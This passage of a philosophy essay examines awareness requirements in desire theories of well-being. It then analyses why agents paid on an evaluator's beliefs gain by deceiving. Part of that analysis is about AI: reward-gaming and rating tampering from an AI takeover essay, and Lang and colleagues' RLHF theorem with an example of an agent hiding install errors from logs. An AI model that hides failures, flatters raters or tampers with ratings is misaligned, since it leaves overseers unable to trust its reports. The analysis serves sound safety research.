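But the amount cancelled is only as large as the wish to know. Yu concedes that somebody's desire for people to flourish centuries from now might be much stronger than her desire to know whether they will. On Yu's view, this person benefits a great deal if they do flourish. Few people who deny that unknown fulfilment benefits anyone will accept this. And if Parfit doesn't care about finding out whether the stranger recovers, he gains the full 5. Yu accepts this, but it's odd that Parfit benefits more from the recovery if he is less interested in hearing about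 it.

Timing is also a problem, because Parfit presumably wants to know how the stranger is doing from the day they meet. The frustration of this wish therefore begins long before the recovery and can't hide a gain that comes later. Yu replies that the wish is conditional on there being something to know, and that there is nothing to know until the stranger is cured or about to be. That fits a wish to know the final outcome, but not a worried person's wish to know how the stranger is today.

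### The two Parfits

Forrester's main objection to this explanation uses two duplicates of Parfit in different worlds. Both want the number of atoms in their world to be prime, and both want to know whether it is. Neither ever finds out. The number is prime only in the first duplicate's world. Forrester works out how well off each would be on Yu's approach:

| Strength of the wish about atoms | Strength of the wish to know | First duplicate (prime) | Second duplicate (not prime) |
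|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 − 10 = −9 | −1 − 10 = −11 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 − 1 = 9 | −10 − 1 = −11 |

If the wish to know is much stronger than the wish about atoms, the two totals are close enough for us to confuse them. Forrester thinks the wish about atoms is usually stronger, and then the totals are far apart, yet the duplicates still seem equally well off.

This is a good objection, and it doesn't depend much on which strengths are usual. The wish to know lowers both totals by the same amount, so the difference between them is always twice the strength of the wish about atoms. Yu's explanation was that an overlooked frustration hides a real gain, but it can't hide the difference here because both duplicates suffer it. If they still seem equally well off, Yu needs another explanation. The objection won't persuade someone like Lukas, who is willing to say that the first duplicate's life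 really is better.

Forrester adds a dilemma. If every desire necessarily came with a desire to know that it was fulfilled, that second desire would come with a third, and so on. We would then have infinitely many desires, and most of our well-being would depend on what we knew about our own minds. If the desire to know is only a common human trait, which is all that Yu claims, there could be creatures without it. Forrester's example is a dog that wants its owner to be home while he is hiding in the bathroom. The dog has no concept of knowledge, so it can't want to know where its owner is, but it doesn't seem better off until it finds him.

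The dog probably wants its owner's company, though, and it doesn't have that while he is behind the bathroom door. The example is also a problem for Forrester, who requires that the dog be aware of its own desire. A referee pointed out that a dog has no concept of desire either. Forrester replies that awareness, unlike desire, doesn't require concepts.

### Success after death and news that comes late

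If people benefit only from what they are aware of, nobody benefits from what happens after they die. Forrester counts this in his theory's favour. In *Posthumous Harm*, Heathwood (2025) reports his impression that most people, when asked, deny that events after death can benefit or harm the person who died. *Posthumous Repugnancy* (Kultgen 2022) describes two examples from Ben Bramble that also support this view. Van Gogh and Emily Dickinson had unfortunate lives and enormous success after they died. If that success benefited them, their lives weren't so bad after all, which Bramble thinks is clearly false.

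Kultgen notes that people whose success came only after their death may have wanted it in their lifetimes. A harder case for Forrester is Grant and Phillips-Brown's example of working to make your name live on after your death. On his theory, your life goes equally well whether people remember you or forget you within a week. Some people will accept this, but they needn't also accept an awareness requirement. They may deny the benefit only because the dead no longer exist, which was also the reply to Bramble's argument for the experience requirement.

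Late news is a more everyday problem for Forrester's theory. A woman is waiting to hear about her daughter's operation. It succeeds at ten o'clock, and the surgeon rings at noon. On the theory, the success does nothing for the mother during those two hours. This is plausible as a claim about how she is doing at eleven, when she is frantic. But when she hears the news, she'll think that things had already turned out well for her before the surgeon rang, and that she had been worrying for nothing.

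The theory has more trouble when the good thing ends before the person learns of it. Forrester says that a person doesn't benefit if she learns of it only after she has stopped wanting it or after it has ended. His example is a friend's promotion, which you hear about long after a quarrel has made you stop caring. That seems right, because you no longer want it. But suppose you want your sister to enjoy her week in Lisbon, and she tells you when she gets home that she loved it. You still care and you now know, but her enjoyment is over. Taken literally, the theory implies that it never benefited you. Forrester could answer that you also want it to be true that she *enjoyed* the week, which is still true when she tells you. He probably needs this answer, because much good news is about things that have finished.

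### Whether unknown frustration is a harm

All of this has been about benefits. Suppose that a person can't benefit from a fulfilled desire without knowing about it. It's a separate question whether an unfulfilled desire can harm her without her knowing. On a *symmetric* version of the requirement, it can't, because only known frustration harms. On an *asymmetric* version, frustration harms regardless. The middle two rows of this table show the difference, along with the simple desire theory, which has no knowledge condition at all:

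| | Simple desire theory | Symmetric version | Asymmetric version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fulfilled, and she knows | Benefit | Benefit | Benefit |
| Fulfilled, and she doesn't know | Benefit | Nothing | Nothing |
| Unfulfilled, and she doesn't know | Harm | Nothing | Harm |
| Unfulfilled, and she knows | Harm | Harm | Harm |

Many philosophers believe that a person can be harmed without knowing it. Kultgen quotes Joel Feinberg, who wants a good reputation for its own sake and thinks that a libel would injure him even if he never learned of it. In David Boonin's example, as Timmerman describes it in a review, Carol and Bob have agreed to be monogamous, but Carol secretly cheats on Bob, who never finds out and whose experiences stay the same. But these philosophers don't generally hold the asymmetric version. *Posthumous Harm and Changing Desires* explains that Boonin's view rests on the principle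 that making what someone wants true benefits her and making it false harms her. This is the simple theory, which Lukas also holds.

Yu states and rejects a symmetric version, "Conjunctive Desire Satisfactionism", which requires true belief for both benefit and harm, but names nobody who holds it. Sumner's theory is probably the closest to the asymmetric version, since it holds that unknown facts can make a person worse off than she thinks but never better off. Even in that theory, though, the facts undermine her well-being rather than add a harm.

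Forrester never states a rule for harm. He does say that his view is asymmetric, because someone can be badly off while believing he is well off, but not the reverse. This sounds like the asymmetric version, though "badly off" may only mean that the person lacks the benefits he thinks he has.

Two of Forrester's arguments need the symmetric version. If unknown frustration is a harm, the duplicate of Parfit in the world without a prime number of atoms is worse off than the other duplicate, and Forrester faces a smaller version of the problem he raised for Yu. The Lois Lane case is even clearer, because Forrester says that she starts out well off and becomes worse off when she learns that Superman is Kent. If each of her wishes has a strength of 10, then on the symmetric version she gets 10 at first and 0 once she knows whom she kissed. On the asymmetric version, the unknown frustration counts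 from the start, so she gets 0 both before and after she learns the truth.

Yu's own objection to awareness requirements works only against symmetric ones. In Yu's example, two businessmen want love and respect but have no opinion about whether they get them, and only one does. Yu thinks that man has the better life, but on a symmetric version neither man's desire affects him. The asymmetric version gives Yu's verdict, because the man who lacks love and respect is harmed and the other isn't.

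The asymmetric version brings back half of the problem that the awareness requirement was meant to solve. If Parfit never hears what happened to the stranger, a recovery does nothing for him, but a death makes his life worse. Wishes about distant people could then only harm him, so he would be better off not caring about anyone he was going to lose touch with.

It's also unclear whether an unfulfilled desire is a harm or just a missing benefit. Shelly Kagan doubts that it's a harm. Heathwood (2022), in *Ill-Being for Desire Satisfactionists*, answers him by comparing two cloudy days. On one you don't care about the weather, and on the other you want sun. The second day seems worse for you, so the unfulfilled desire looks like a harm. But we naturally imagine that you can see the clouds. If you spend both days in a windowless room without knowing the weather, it's much less clear that the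 second is worse.

Heathwood tentatively concludes that harm consists in getting something you are averse to. Kelley agrees in *What Should the Desire Theorist Say About Ill-Being?*, arguing that nothing can be bad for you in itself unless you have a negative attitude towards it. On this view, you can be harmed by something without knowing that it has happened. If Bob hates the idea of Carol cheating on him, he is harmed when she does, even if he suspects nothing. But the view makes the asymmetric version easier to accept, because a person who would like the number of atoms to be prime needn't be averse to its not being prime. It doesn't help with the stranger, since Parfit probably is averse to the stranger's dying.

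The choice between the versions also affects whether it is good for someone to find out. Forrester says that it's rational to pay to learn that your desires are fulfilled, but you can only pay to learn *whether* they are. Suppose Marta wants her brother to have forgiven her, with a strength of 10. She has no belief either way, but thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that he has. Asking him has an expected value of 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 10 = −4 on either version. On the symmetric version, not asking is worth 0, so for her own sake she shouldn't ask. On the asymmetric version, not asking is worth −7, because his resentment probably harms her already, so she should ask. If a friend knows that her brother hasn't forgiven her, keeping it from her protects her from the harm on the symmetric version, but on the asymmetric version it spares her only the distress of hearing it.

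## Why an agent scored on belief or report can gain by deceiving

A friend who keeps bad news from Marta may be thinking only of her, but many people can gain from what someone else believes, because their pay or next job depends on it.

Suppose that Nadia has moved abroad and wants the roses on her father's grave to stay alive. She wants this for its own sake, and she doesn't expect to go back. She hires a gardener, Piotr, and pays him according to how satisfied she is. Piotr can sometimes do better by deceiving her, and the argument for this is general:

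1. An agent's score depends on the world only through what someone believes or reports.
2. Some act changes that belief or report without fulfilling the desire.
3. That act is sometimes cheaper than fulfilling the desire.
4. The agent finds the act, and does whatever scores best.

So the agent will sometimes leave the desire unfulfilled and change the belief or report instead.

Let Nadia's desire have an intensity of 10. Piotr scores 10 if she believes the roses are alive and −10 if she believes they are dead. Keeping them alive takes 5 points off his score, and writing to tell her they are alive takes off 1, whether or not it is true. If he looks after the roses and tells her, he scores 10 − 5 − 1 = 4. If he lets them die and lies, he scores 10 − 1 = 9.

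Nobody has asked Piotr to deceive anyone. Nadia wanted only live roses, and his incentive to lie is a side effect of how she pays for them. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) describes a branch of AI research where, by contrast, deception is part of the objective from the start, because designers replace the true reward with one that depends on what an observer believes the agent is trying to do.

### Why faking a result can be cheaper than producing it

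Nadia could ask for photographs. AI safety researchers worry about checks like this in general, because far fewer things have to go right to produce a particular sensor reading than to make the world match it. Piotr has to deal with drought, greenfly and deer year after year to keep the roses alive, but he could send Nadia last year's photograph or a photograph of other live roses.

Looking after the roses and photographing them is one way to convince Nadia, so the easiest way to convince her can't take more effort than the easiest way to do that, and it may take much less. The more ways there are to convince her, the more likely it is that one of them takes little effort, though an easier way may not exist in a given case.

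Sometimes the easiest way to make someone believe they have what they want is to give it to them. If Nadia asks for a glass of water, the easiest way to make her believe she is drinking water is to give her some. Heathwood relied on this in the birthday party case, where playing easy listening is the best way to make the man think he is hearing it.

An evaluator can also raise the cost of lying by asking for proof. With these numbers, Piotr will lie only if a convincing lie costs less than the 6 it costs to look after the roses and say so. Asking for a live video call from the graveside might deter him. *Appendices*, a supplement to an essay on how AI training could lead to an AI takeover, considers the same remedy for Alex, an imaginary AI model whose developer trains it on human ratings. Asking for proof would probably work well in mathematics and physics, where proofs and demonstrations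 are unusually easy to check. In economics or policy, the argument that evaluators find most persuasive is often not the correct one, so asking for arguments partly rewards persuasiveness.

Nadia might instead send a cousin to inspect the grave. That would stop Piotr from using last year's photograph, but his score would now depend on what the cousin believes. *Appendices* imagines a long chain of such inspectors, in which Alex talks to third-graders while sixth-graders judge its honesty, then to sixth-graders while ninth-graders judge it, and so on. The hope is that Alex would learn always to be honest, in case someone better informed was checking. But the developer can't keep finding better-informed people, and Alex could behave at all times as if the best available evaluators were watching. It would then avoid every deception that those evaluators would catch, and only those. (A theorem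 about training on human feedback makes a related point precise for evaluators who see only part of what happened.)

### Whether the agent will find the trick and use it

The last premise is false of many people. An honest gardener would look after the roses even if he could get away with lying, and Nadia may happen to have hired one. But suppose she replaces any gardener who leaves her dissatisfied. After a few years she'll probably have one whose messages please her, and he may be a good gardener, a liar or an optimist who never looks closely at the leaves. Her way of choosing doesn't distinguish between them. Training an AI system on ratings is similar, since it strengthens whatever behaviour led to high ratings.

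It therefore helps to define deception without reference to motive. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) compares an AI agent's final report with the complete record of what it did. The paper uses the term "agentic upward deception" for cases where the report gives the user an impression of success that the record contradicts. It treats this as behavior that emerges when users can't see everything, not as a malicious plan. By the same standard, the optimist who reports healthy roses without checking has also misled Nadia.

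A better reason to doubt the last premise is that learning to deceive well usually involves deceiving badly first. Piotr's first faked photograph might show the wrong headstone, and Nadia would dock his pay. An agent that learns by trial and error could give up on deception at that point, which offers some protection against agents that can't plan. But a more capable agent could work out what Nadia would notice before it tried anything, so its search for the highest-scoring option would include looking for tricks she won't detect.

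### Evaluators who expect deception

If Nadia knows that Piotr does better by lying, why would she believe him?

She could ignore everything he writes, and then he would gain nothing by lying or by telling the truth. But if she has no way of checking and assumes that the roses are dead whatever he writes, looking after them scores −15 and doing nothing scores −10, so he would stop gardening as well as stop deceiving her.

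More often, evaluators believe what they hear but discount it. *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) showed that managers can still have a reason to inflate their company's earnings when investors do this. Economists have argued that managers have no such reason, because investors expect some inflation and allow for it, so inflating can't raise the share price for long. In Stein's model, managers can raise this year's earnings by sacrificing more of next year's, for example by cutting back on service to clients, and investors can't see them do it. Managers inflate earnings even though investors guess the amount correctly and subtract it, so nobody is fooled.

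Managers inflate their figures because each takes the investors' discount as given. Investors expect inflated figures, so a manager who reports honestly looks worse than she is. Everyone would be better off if nobody inflated and nobody discounted, but that situation isn't stable, because a manager could then fool investors by inflating.

Stein's formula also gives the size of the waste. Suppose the discount rate is 10 per cent, managers sell a tenth of their shares each year, and investors treat half of any rise in earnings as permanent. At the margin, a manager will then give up about $1.83 of next year's earnings to show one more dollar this year. A manager who never sold shares would give up at most $1.10. The waste grows as managers care more about the current share price, or as investors rely more on current earnings. *Career Concerns Incentives* (2009) tested the underlying mechanism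 in a laboratory and found initial evidence that people make a costly effort to look more able than they are.

Stein's managers don't end up deceiving anyone, so his model supports a slightly different conclusion from the argument about Piotr. An evaluator can be right on average and still reward effort put into appearances.

### Deceptions that come to light

Piotr's lie scores 9 if Nadia never learns the truth. If she learns it before she pays him, his 10 becomes −10, so he loses 20. If the probability of discovery is *p*, lying is worth 9 − 20*p* on average, which is more than the 4 for honest work whenever *p* is below 25 per cent. Nadia can still deter him at a lower probability by adding a penalty, but the penalty needed rises quickly as the probability falls. At 5 per cent, it would have to be more than 80, on top of the 20 he already loses.

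Alex's developer can punish only the deceptions it discovers, so if Alex learns from the penalties, part of what it learns is to avoid the kinds that people discover. If a deception worked many times before anyone noticed it, one late penalty may not be enough to undo the habit.

The chance of being caught depends partly on who is being scored. *Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (Clarke 2020) discusses police departments whose chiefs' careers depend on reported crime. A department can lower that figure by preventing crimes or by discouraging people from reporting them. Clarke thinks people who tamper with such figures tend to get caught, as eventually happened with CompStat, the New York police's crime-tracking system, but that machine-learning systems may be harder to catch because it is hard to see how they work. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that such systems are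 much easier to look inside than people, so replacing one person with one system needn't make detection harder. Replacing a whole institution might make it harder, because an institution's members leave records and can question one another.

Working for Nadia over many seasons gives Piotr a reason to be honest only if she is likely enough to discover the true condition of the roses along the way. Over ten seasons of honest work, he scores 40. If he lies, and she finds out and dismisses him after the first season, he scores only 9. But if she never finds out, he scores 90, so repetition increases his gain from lying. With these numbers, honesty is the better policy only if she has at least roughly a one-in-five chance of discovering the truth each season.

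An agent can have an incentive to deceive even when the truth is certain to come out, and even when the agent isn't selfish. *Dynamic Information Design with Diminishing Sensitivity Over News* (2019) studies someone who wants only to make another person feel as good as possible, counting any later disappointment. Suppose the roses have died and Nadia, who thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that they are alive, will definitely learn the truth next month. Suppose also that the effect of news on her mood grows with the square root of the change in her confidence, and that bad news counts double. Telling her the truth today scores −2√0.5 (about −1.41). Raising her confidence to 75 per cent today and letting her find out next month scores √0.25 − 2√0.75 (about −1.23). False hope scores higher because falling from 75 per cent hurts only a little more than falling from 50, and her pleasure at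 today's good news outweighs the difference. If bad news counted four times as much as good, telling her the truth today would score higher.

The paper also covers the case where the listener knows all this. Unless people mind bad news much more than they like good news, she stops believing any encouraging message, even a true one. So Piotr can lose his credibility whether he is kind or greedy.

### The same choices under four theories of well-being

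So far Piotr's score has depended on what Nadia believes. Suppose instead that someone who can see everything scores him on how much good he does her, minus his costs. His score now depends on the theory of well-being, because theories differ over when Nadia benefits or is harmed. Each theory gives 10 for a benefit and −10 for a harm.

Piotr has four options. If Nadia hears nothing from him, she concludes that the roses have died. (Where they have, count this as knowing it.)

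| Theory | Keeps them alive and tells her | Keeps them alive, silently | Lets them die and assures her they're alive | Does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted desire theory | 4 | **5** | −11 | −10 |
| Heathwood's theory | 4 | −15 | **9** | −10 |
| Awareness requirement, symmetric | **4** | −5 | −1 | −10 |
| Awareness requirement, asymmetric | **4** | −5 | −11 | −10 |

On the unrestricted theory, telling Nadia is a waste of effort, because the roses do her the same good whether or not she hears about them. *Deception and the Desires That Speak Against It*, by Fehige and Wessels, suggests a way to avoid this odd result. It discusses intrinsic desires not to have false beliefs, which make a false belief part of the harm and not just a cause of it. If Nadia has such a desire about the roses, with an intensity of 1, the score for telling her rises to 5 and the score for lying falls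 to −12. The score for silence falls to 4, because silence leaves her wrongly believing that the roses are dead.

On Heathwood's theory, lying scores much higher than gardening. It would score higher however little effort the gardening took, because the lie makes Nadia exactly as well off as live roses would.

The symmetric awareness requirement seems to solve the problem, since only knowledge of a fulfilled desire benefits her. But now suppose that a drought raises the cost of keeping the roses alive from 5 to 11:

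| Theory | Keeps them alive and tells her | Keeps them alive, silently | Lets them die and assures her they're alive | Does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted desire theory | −2 | **−1** | −11 | −10 |
| Heathwood's theory | −2 | −21 | **9** | −10 |
| Awareness requirement, symmetric | −2 | −11 | **−1** | −10 |
| Awareness requirement, asymmetric | **−2** | −11 | −11 | −10 |

On the symmetric version, lying is now better than keeping the roses alive and telling her, as it is whenever keeping them alive costs more than 10. Forrester criticised Heathwood's theory for making false belief an efficient route to well-being, but a symmetric version of Forrester's own requirement has a milder form of the same fault. On the asymmetric version, lying is never the best option. If the cost rises above 19, Piotr should do nothing, and he gains nothing by covering it up.

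### Hiding bad news

Lying can be the best option even on a theory that gives no credit for false beliefs. The lie doesn't benefit Nadia on the symmetric version, but it prevents her from *knowing* that the roses are dead, so it scores −1 instead of −10.

Instead of lying, Piotr could send a vague message about the late spring that leaves her with no opinion about the roses. Sending it also takes 1 off the score. On the symmetric version, the vague message scores −1, the same as the lie, even though it gives her no false belief. On Heathwood's theory it also scores −1, which is better than letting her learn the truth but much worse than the 9 for lying. On the other two theories it scores −11, because the roses are dead and sending the message takes off 1.

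So requiring awareness for a benefit removes the reward for false good news, but it doesn't remove the reward for hiding bad news unless unknown frustration also counts as a harm. (If an unfulfilled desire is only a missing benefit and not a harm at all, there is nothing to gain by hiding it. Doing nothing would then score 0.)

The difference grows when an agent has several tasks. Suppose Nadia has five desires of intensity 10 and Piotr has fulfilled three of them. Leaving costs aside, a full report scores 30 − 20 = 10 on the symmetric version. A report that mentions only the successes scores 30, provided Nadia forms no view about the other two desires. Falsely claiming that all five were fulfilled also scores 30 on the symmetric version, but it scores 50 on Heathwood's theory. Omitting the two failures is also safer than lying about them, because it leaves no false statement for anyone to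 find later.

Nadia might become suspicious about what Piotr leaves out. Economists have worked out when such suspicion is enough to make people disclose what they know, in models where they can withhold evidence but can't fake it. Suppose a gardener has three rose bushes, anywhere from none to three are equally likely to have survived, and he can send genuine photographs. If gardeners never sent any, Nadia's best guess would be the average, 1.5 survivors. A gardener with two or three would therefore send photographs. Silence would then mean one or none, an average of 0.5, so a gardener with one would send a photograph too. In the end only a gardener with no live bushes stays silent, so Nadia can infer from silence that none survived.

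*Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) credits this result to Grossman (1981) and Milgrom (1981), and lists two cases in which it fails. The first is when disclosure costs something. If a photograph costs slightly more than half a bush is worth, a gardener with one survivor won't disclose it. The second, from Dye (1985), is when the evaluator may not know whether the agent has any information to disclose. Suppose that half of all gardeners haven't visited the grave this month. A silent gardener may then not know how many bushes have survived, so Nadia's best guess rises to about 1.17. Gardeners who know that one bush or none has survived now do better by staying silent.

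Real people aren't suspicious enough even in the simple case. In the experiment reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), senders who could disclose private information to receivers disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Without repeated feedback, many receivers weren't pessimistic enough about what silence meant. Senders' beliefs about receivers' reactions were accurate on average, and those who expected to gain more from silence withheld more.

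### Changing the rating but not the belief

Suppose Nadia now pays Piotr according to the star rating she gives him on a website. He can now change the rating without changing her belief. He can admit that the roses are dead, praise her devotion to her father, mention that he would lose his job over a bad rating, and ask for five stars. She may give him five stars even though she knows he failed.

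Flattery can also work by changing her beliefs, if it makes her trust him more. But pressure of this kind can work without a false belief, so informing the evaluator better doesn't protect against it. If the cousin inspects the grave, Nadia learns more about the roses, but she finds it just as hard to give one star to a man who has begged her not to. An anonymous rating might make that easier, but it wouldn't stop a faked photograph from misleading her.

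Using many different evaluators helps only with errors they don't share. *Appendices* points out that mistakes from one person's politics or education might cancel out across a varied group, but that flattery works on nearly everyone.

An agent can also change the recorded rating without changing what the evaluator believes. Alex might alter the software so that a thumbs-down is recorded as a thumbs-up, or show evaluators a fake attention check telling them to press thumbs-up. *Appendices* treats such tampering as more speculative than ordinary manipulation, partly because opportunities may be rare and people who discovered it would be much more alarmed and punish it more severely.

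### Why a better theory of well-being doesn't fix the score

In the two tables, the scorer could see the grave and read Nadia's mind. Suppose instead that the scorer has to ask her whether the roses are alive, and that she answers sincerely. She says yes if Piotr has looked after them and told her, or if he has lied. She says no if he has looked after them silently or done nothing. With 5 deducted for the gardening, a scorer who takes her answers at face value will give Piotr 4 for gardening and telling her, −15 for gardening silently, 9 for lying and −10 for doing nothing. These are the scores on Heathwood's theory, but the scorer will give them whichever theory the scorer holds. Even a scorer who believes that only live roses can benefit Nadia will therefore reward Piotr for lying about dead ones.

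A theory of well-being gives a *criterion* for what makes someone's life go well, while a survey answer or a rating is a *measure*, a way to find out how well it is going. The asymmetric awareness requirement may be a good criterion, but it doesn't change Piotr's incentives unless someone can find out whether the roses are alive.

The same gap exists for theories on which well-being depends only on the person's own point of view. *Life satisfaction and its discontents* (2025) examines the view that well-being consists in being satisfied with one's life. It argues that this view gives the same verdicts as a desire theory that counts only desires about one's life as a whole, and may be the same theory. Even if the view is correct, a person's satisfaction with her life can differ from the number she gives an interviewer. Measures of subjective well-being are close to becoming a respectable basis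 for public spending, and an official whose budget depends on those numbers can raise them by sending a friendlier interviewer.

Heathwood's theory has this problem too, although it makes well-being depend so little on the world outside a person's mind. If Piotr gets five stars by begging, Nadia is no better off on that theory, because she still believes that the roses are dead.

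## A proof for evaluators who see only part of what happened

Piotr could gain by lying because Nadia couldn't see the grave. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves a general result about agents in his position. The result concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains an AI model to produce outputs that human evaluators prefer.

In a simple form of RLHF, an evaluator compares two attempts at a task and picks the one she prefers. A program uses many such choices to estimate how much she values each outcome, and the developer trains the AI model to score as highly as possible on those estimates. Often the evaluator sees only part of what the model does. For example, ChatGPT users can give an answer a thumbs-up without seeing the web pages it drew on. Earlier theory assumed that the evaluator sees everything the model does.

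### True return and apparent return

The model has four ingredients:

- The *true return*, G(s), is how much the evaluator would value a complete sequence of events s if she knew all of it.
- The *observation*, O(s), is the part she sees. Different sequences can produce the same observation.
- Her *belief*, B(s′ | o), is the probability she gives to the sequence s′ after observing o. These probabilities have to add up to 1, but they needn't be reasonable.
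- The *apparent return*, G_obs(s), is how much s seems to be worth, given what she sees. It is the average true return of the sequences that she thinks may have happened, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is:

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′), summing over every possible sequence s′

An agent's *policy* is how it chooses what to do. Let J be a policy's average true return and J_obs its average apparent return. The developer wants a high J, but the learning program treats the evaluator's choices as if she had seen everything, so it learns G_obs instead of G, and training then maximises J_obs. In Marta's case, G corresponds to her score by fact and G_obs to her score by belief, except that belief now comes in degrees.

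The evaluator's *overestimation error* for a sequence is G_obs − G if that is positive, and 0 otherwise. Her *underestimation error* is G − G_obs if that is positive, and 0 otherwise.

A policy shows *deceptive inflation* relative to another if its J_obs is higher and the evaluator overestimates it more on average. It shows *overjustification* if the evaluator underestimates it less on average but its J is lower, as when an agent sacrifices actual performance to look good. Suppose a doctoral student has an hour a week with her adviser. She could explain last week's work in fifteen minutes and use the rest to plan what to do next. If she spends the whole hour on last week's work, the adviser learns more about what she did, but the project suffers.

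### The theorem and why it holds

The theorem compares two policies. One has the highest possible J but not the highest J_obs, and the other has the highest possible J_obs but not the highest J. Lang and colleagues prove that the second policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with the first. They assume that the same events always produce the same observation. The proof is short:

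1. For any sequence, the overestimation error minus the underestimation error equals G_obs − G, because at least one of the two errors is always 0.
2. Averaging over everything a policy might do, its average overestimation minus its average underestimation equals J_obs − J.
3. The second policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the first, so J_obs − J is larger for it.
4. That requires either more overestimation or less underestimation. More overestimation with a higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and less underestimation with a lower J is overjustification.

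Most of this is arithmetic that would hold for any score that can differ from the truth. The link to AI training comes from a separate result, that RLHF with unlimited data selects the policy with the highest J_obs. This result assumes that the evaluator usually picks the attempt that seems better to her, and does so more often when the difference seems larger. Real people don't follow this pattern as closely, but Lang and colleagues expect the problems in practice to be at least as bad.

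The theorem applies only when the policy that looks best isn't the best. It classifies that failure but doesn't imply that training will produce it. The failure may be overjustification alone, in which case the agent may be giving the evaluator a *more* accurate picture. Suppose hard pruning is best for Nadia's roses but looks like vandalism in a photograph, so Piotr prunes them lightly. The roses do worse because he wanted to avoid an unfair judgement, but he hasn't misled Nadia about anything.

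The theorem also doesn't assume that the agent intends to deceive, because the definitions refer only to the evaluator's errors and the two returns. In one of the paper's examples, an agent sometimes starts in a bad position through no fault of its own. When it does, it passes up a worthwhile step because taking it would reveal the bad start. This counts as deceptive inflation even if the agent has no idea what the evaluator believes.

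*RLHS* (2025) raises a different limitation, that the model covers only the interaction itself and not what happens later to a user who acts on a false impression.

### How suspicious the evaluator has to be

Lang and colleagues illustrate the theorem with an agent that has to install the drivers for a graphics card and then CUDA, a package that lets programs use the card for calculations. The evaluator sees only a log. Installing the drivers always works and is worth 1. Installing CUDA is worth another 10 if it works and −5 if it fails with an error message in the log.

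The agent can also add an instruction that discards error messages, so the log still records successes but not failures. The evaluator dislikes a hidden failure more than an open one by an amount *r*, so a hidden failure is worth −5 − *r*.

Suppose the log shows that the drivers were installed and contains nothing about CUDA. Either the agent stopped after installing the drivers, for a total of 1, or it also tried to install CUDA, failed and hid the error, for a total of −4 − *r*. If the evaluator gives the hidden failure a probability of *h*, she expects a total of 1 − *h*(5 + *r*).

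Let *r* be 1, and suppose that CUDA installs successfully half the time. The table gives average returns for the agent's three sensible options, with the best in each column in bold:

| What the agent does | True return | Apparent return if *h* is 50% | Apparent return if *h* is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs the drivers and stops | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and logs any error | **3.5** | 3.5 | **3.5** |
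| Tries CUDA and hides any error | 3 | **4.5** | 3.3 |

At 50 per cent suspicion, hiding errors makes the agent's work worth 0.5 less but look worth 1 more. The evaluator values the work correctly when the agent logs honestly but overestimates it by 1.5 on average when the agent hides errors, so hiding errors is deceptive inflation.

The two ways of trying CUDA differ only when the installation fails. An open failure then looks worth 1 − 5 = −4, and a hidden one looks worth 1 − *h*(5 + *r*). Honest logging therefore scores higher when

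−4 > 1 − *h*(5 + *r*), or *h* > 5 / (5 + *r*).

With *r* at 1, the evaluator has to be more than 83 per cent sure that a silent log hides a failure. If she minds hidden failures much more, with *r* at 5, that threshold falls to 50 per cent. If she doesn't mind the hiding itself, *r* is 0 and no amount of suspicion is enough. An evaluator who has worked only with honest agents will have seen silent logs only from agents that stopped early, so she probably isn't suspicious enough.

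### When suspicion makes things worse

The evaluator could decide to treat every silent log as a hidden failure. In the example so far, this works well, because an agent that tries CUDA and logs its errors never produces a silent log. But trying CUDA is worthwhile only if it succeeds more than a third of the time. Suppose it succeeds 10 per cent of the time:

| What the agent does | True return | Apparent return if *h* is 50% | Apparent return if *h* is 90% |
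|---|---|---|---|
| Installs the drivers and stops | **1** | −2 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and logs any error | −2.5 | −2.5 | **−2.5** |
| Tries CUDA and hides any error | −3.4 | **−0.7** | −2.9 |

The agent should now stop after the drivers. When the evaluator's suspicion is at 90 per cent, it instead tries an installation that will probably fail, and logs the failure, because if it stopped it would seem to have hidden one. The evaluator isn't wrong about anything, but the work is worth 3.5 less than if the agent had stopped. This is overjustification without deceptive inflation.

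Here, an agent that hides errors always scores higher than one that stops, however suspicious the evaluator is. Both produce the same silent log unless the installation succeeds, in which case the log from the agent that hides errors looks much better.

The evaluator could get the right behaviour by rating a silent log above a successful installation, even though she thinks the installation is more valuable. Lang and colleagues show that even strategic ratings like this can't always work. Suppose an agent has three options. The first is the best, and when it works it looks exactly like the second, but it occasionally misfires and produces the same outcome as the third. If the evaluator rates the appearance shared by the first two above the third outcome, the agent picks the second option, because it never misfires. If she rates the third outcome higher, the agent picks the third option.

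### Testing the prediction and modelling the evaluator's view

Lang and colleagues tested the threshold in a simulation. They trained a learning program on the choices of an evaluator who followed their model exactly, then computed the best policy according to the values the program had learned. They fixed CUDA's success rate at 50 per cent and varied *h* and *r*. The agent switched from hiding errors to logging them exactly where the formula predicts. This confirms the algebra but isn't evidence about real evaluators.

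A second task tests overjustification. The agent has to install Python and then NumPy, a package for numerical work. By default, NumPy appears in the log only if its installation fails, so when it doesn't appear, the agent may have installed it successfully or may have stopped after Python. The agent can instead ask for a long, detailed log, which proves that NumPy was installed but annoys the evaluator. If she is too trusting, the agent skips NumPy, and if she isn't trusting enough, it produces the long log. The simulation matched the prediction in all but four of the settings tested.

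In both tasks, part of the trouble is that the learning program assumes the evaluator saw everything. Lang and colleagues therefore also tried a version that knows what she sees and how she interprets it. It looks for values that would explain her choices *given her beliefs*. They compared the two versions in four settings, with *r* at 1. Bold marks the best policy by true return:

| Task and success rate | What the evaluator makes of a silent log | Ordinary RLHF | RLHF that models her limited view |
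|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% likely to be a hidden failure | Hides errors | Hides errors |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% likely to be a hidden failure | Tries CUDA and logs errors | **Stops after the drivers** |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% likely to be a quiet success | Stops after Python | **Installs NumPy with the default log** |
| NumPy, 50% | 10% likely to be a quiet success | Installs NumPy with the long log | **Installs NumPy with the default log** |

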